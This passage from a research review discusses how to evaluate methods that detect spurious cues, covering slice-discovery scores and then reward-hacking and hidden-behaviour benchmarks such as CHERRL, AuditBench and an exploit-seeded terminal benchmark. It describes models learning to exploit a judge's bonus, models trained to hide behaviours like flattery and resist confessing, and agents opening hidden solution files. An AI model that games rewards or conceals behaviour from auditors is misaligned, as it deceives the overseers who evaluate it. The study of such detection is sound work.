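*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It evaluates them by comparing spurious models with clean ones. This helps test a method, but an analyst with only one robot usually has no clean version to compare it with.

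### Newer scores for slice discovery

Newer evaluations mostly use datasets with known slices and report Precision@10. For each known slice Sᵢ*, they choose the best-matching discovered slice Sⱼ and calculate P₁₀, the share of its ten most typical examples that belong to the known slice. They then average over the m known slices:

Precision@10 = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ P₁₀(Sᵢ*, Sⱼ).

According to *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers prefer this to recall because a method may split a known slice in two or merge it with another, which makes recall depend heavily on what counts as a match.

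Ten examples can make a method look better than it is, so Konforti and colleagues also measure what share of the whole matched slice belongs to the known slice. They tested Domino on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. With one of their models, Domino had a Precision@10 of 0.72, but only 17% of the examples in its matched slices belonged to the known slices. The ten most typical episodes in a robot's log could all come from a single level, so it would be better to take ten from different levels.

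Neither measure penalizes a method for returning many useless slices, because each known slice is compared only with its best match. Some unmatched slices may also be real discoveries. Using their method on a task of adding two digits, Konforti and colleagues found that the model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, an error nobody had planted. They could judge such slices only by inspecting them.

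In the same task, they planted a correlation with the colour red, and their method had a Precision@10 of at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.44 for Domino. However, they had given their model "red" as one of its labelled concepts, so the result doesn't show that the method could find a cue nobody had named.

Yu and colleagues report results for their own method and for Domino on the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced with Domino. On slices caused by correlations, Precision@10 was 47.4% for their method and 36.2% for Domino. On slices of rare examples, the figures were 61.1% and 52.5%. Spurious cues produce slices of the first kind, so both methods did worst on the slices most relevant here.

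Yu and colleagues also propose a coherence score that doesn't require known slices. It is the average number of nearest-neighbour links that a member of a slice has to other members. But their method is designed to maximise this score, which gives it an advantage in any comparison that uses it. Johnson and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat coherence as evidence that a slice is correct.

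### Do the results carry over to agents?

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to plant spurious cues in an agent's observations during reinforcement learning and then score detectors on its trajectories. Yang and colleagues planted such cues but did not test detectors. The closest match is CHERRL, which plants a bias in the reward rather than a cue in the observations. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

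In CHERRL, a language model learns to follow instructions or answer health questions, and another language model judges its answers. Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never did in the other two. It started sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training.

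The detectors had to find this starting point from the questions, answers, scoring criteria and total scores, without seeing the bonus separately. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared answers from different stages of training. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Two monitors that read answers one at a time missed three of the six runs entirely. This comparison doesn't give a false alarm rate, because it includes only runs in which the model exploited the bonus. Each episode is a single answer, so the results don't show whether a detector could find a cue early in a long trajectory.

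A detector's score can depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, using supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. A language-model investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool.

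That tool's success rate was 86.6% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. On models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. Their results also include some of the models they used to develop the tools, which may make the tools look better than they are.

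Another option is to have experts label failures that occur naturally. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), three experts examined 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes for reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Their agreement was high, at 0.847, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But experts can label only the failures they recognise, so a detector's recall on these episodes doesn't measure how well it finds cues that experts miss.

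Automatic labels have a different limitation, which is that they detect the use of a cue only when the action itself reveals it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known exploits into command-line tasks so that a program can flag any run that uses one. This works for an action such as opening a hidden solution file. Turning left towards a lamp is ordinary behavior for a robot, so only an intervention can show whether the robot turned because of the lamp.

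Planted cues also tend to be simple, such as a tag or a favourite phrase, and developers can tune a method until it finds that kind of cue. To check for this, the team should keep whole types of cue out of development, for example by tuning the method on lamps and floor tints and then testing it on clocks and traces of the robot's previous action. The test should also include natural cues that researchers have already confirmed by intervention, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. There are too few of these to estimate recall precisely, and they may be easier to find than most, since people have already found them. But a method that misses most of them is unlikely to find subtler ones.
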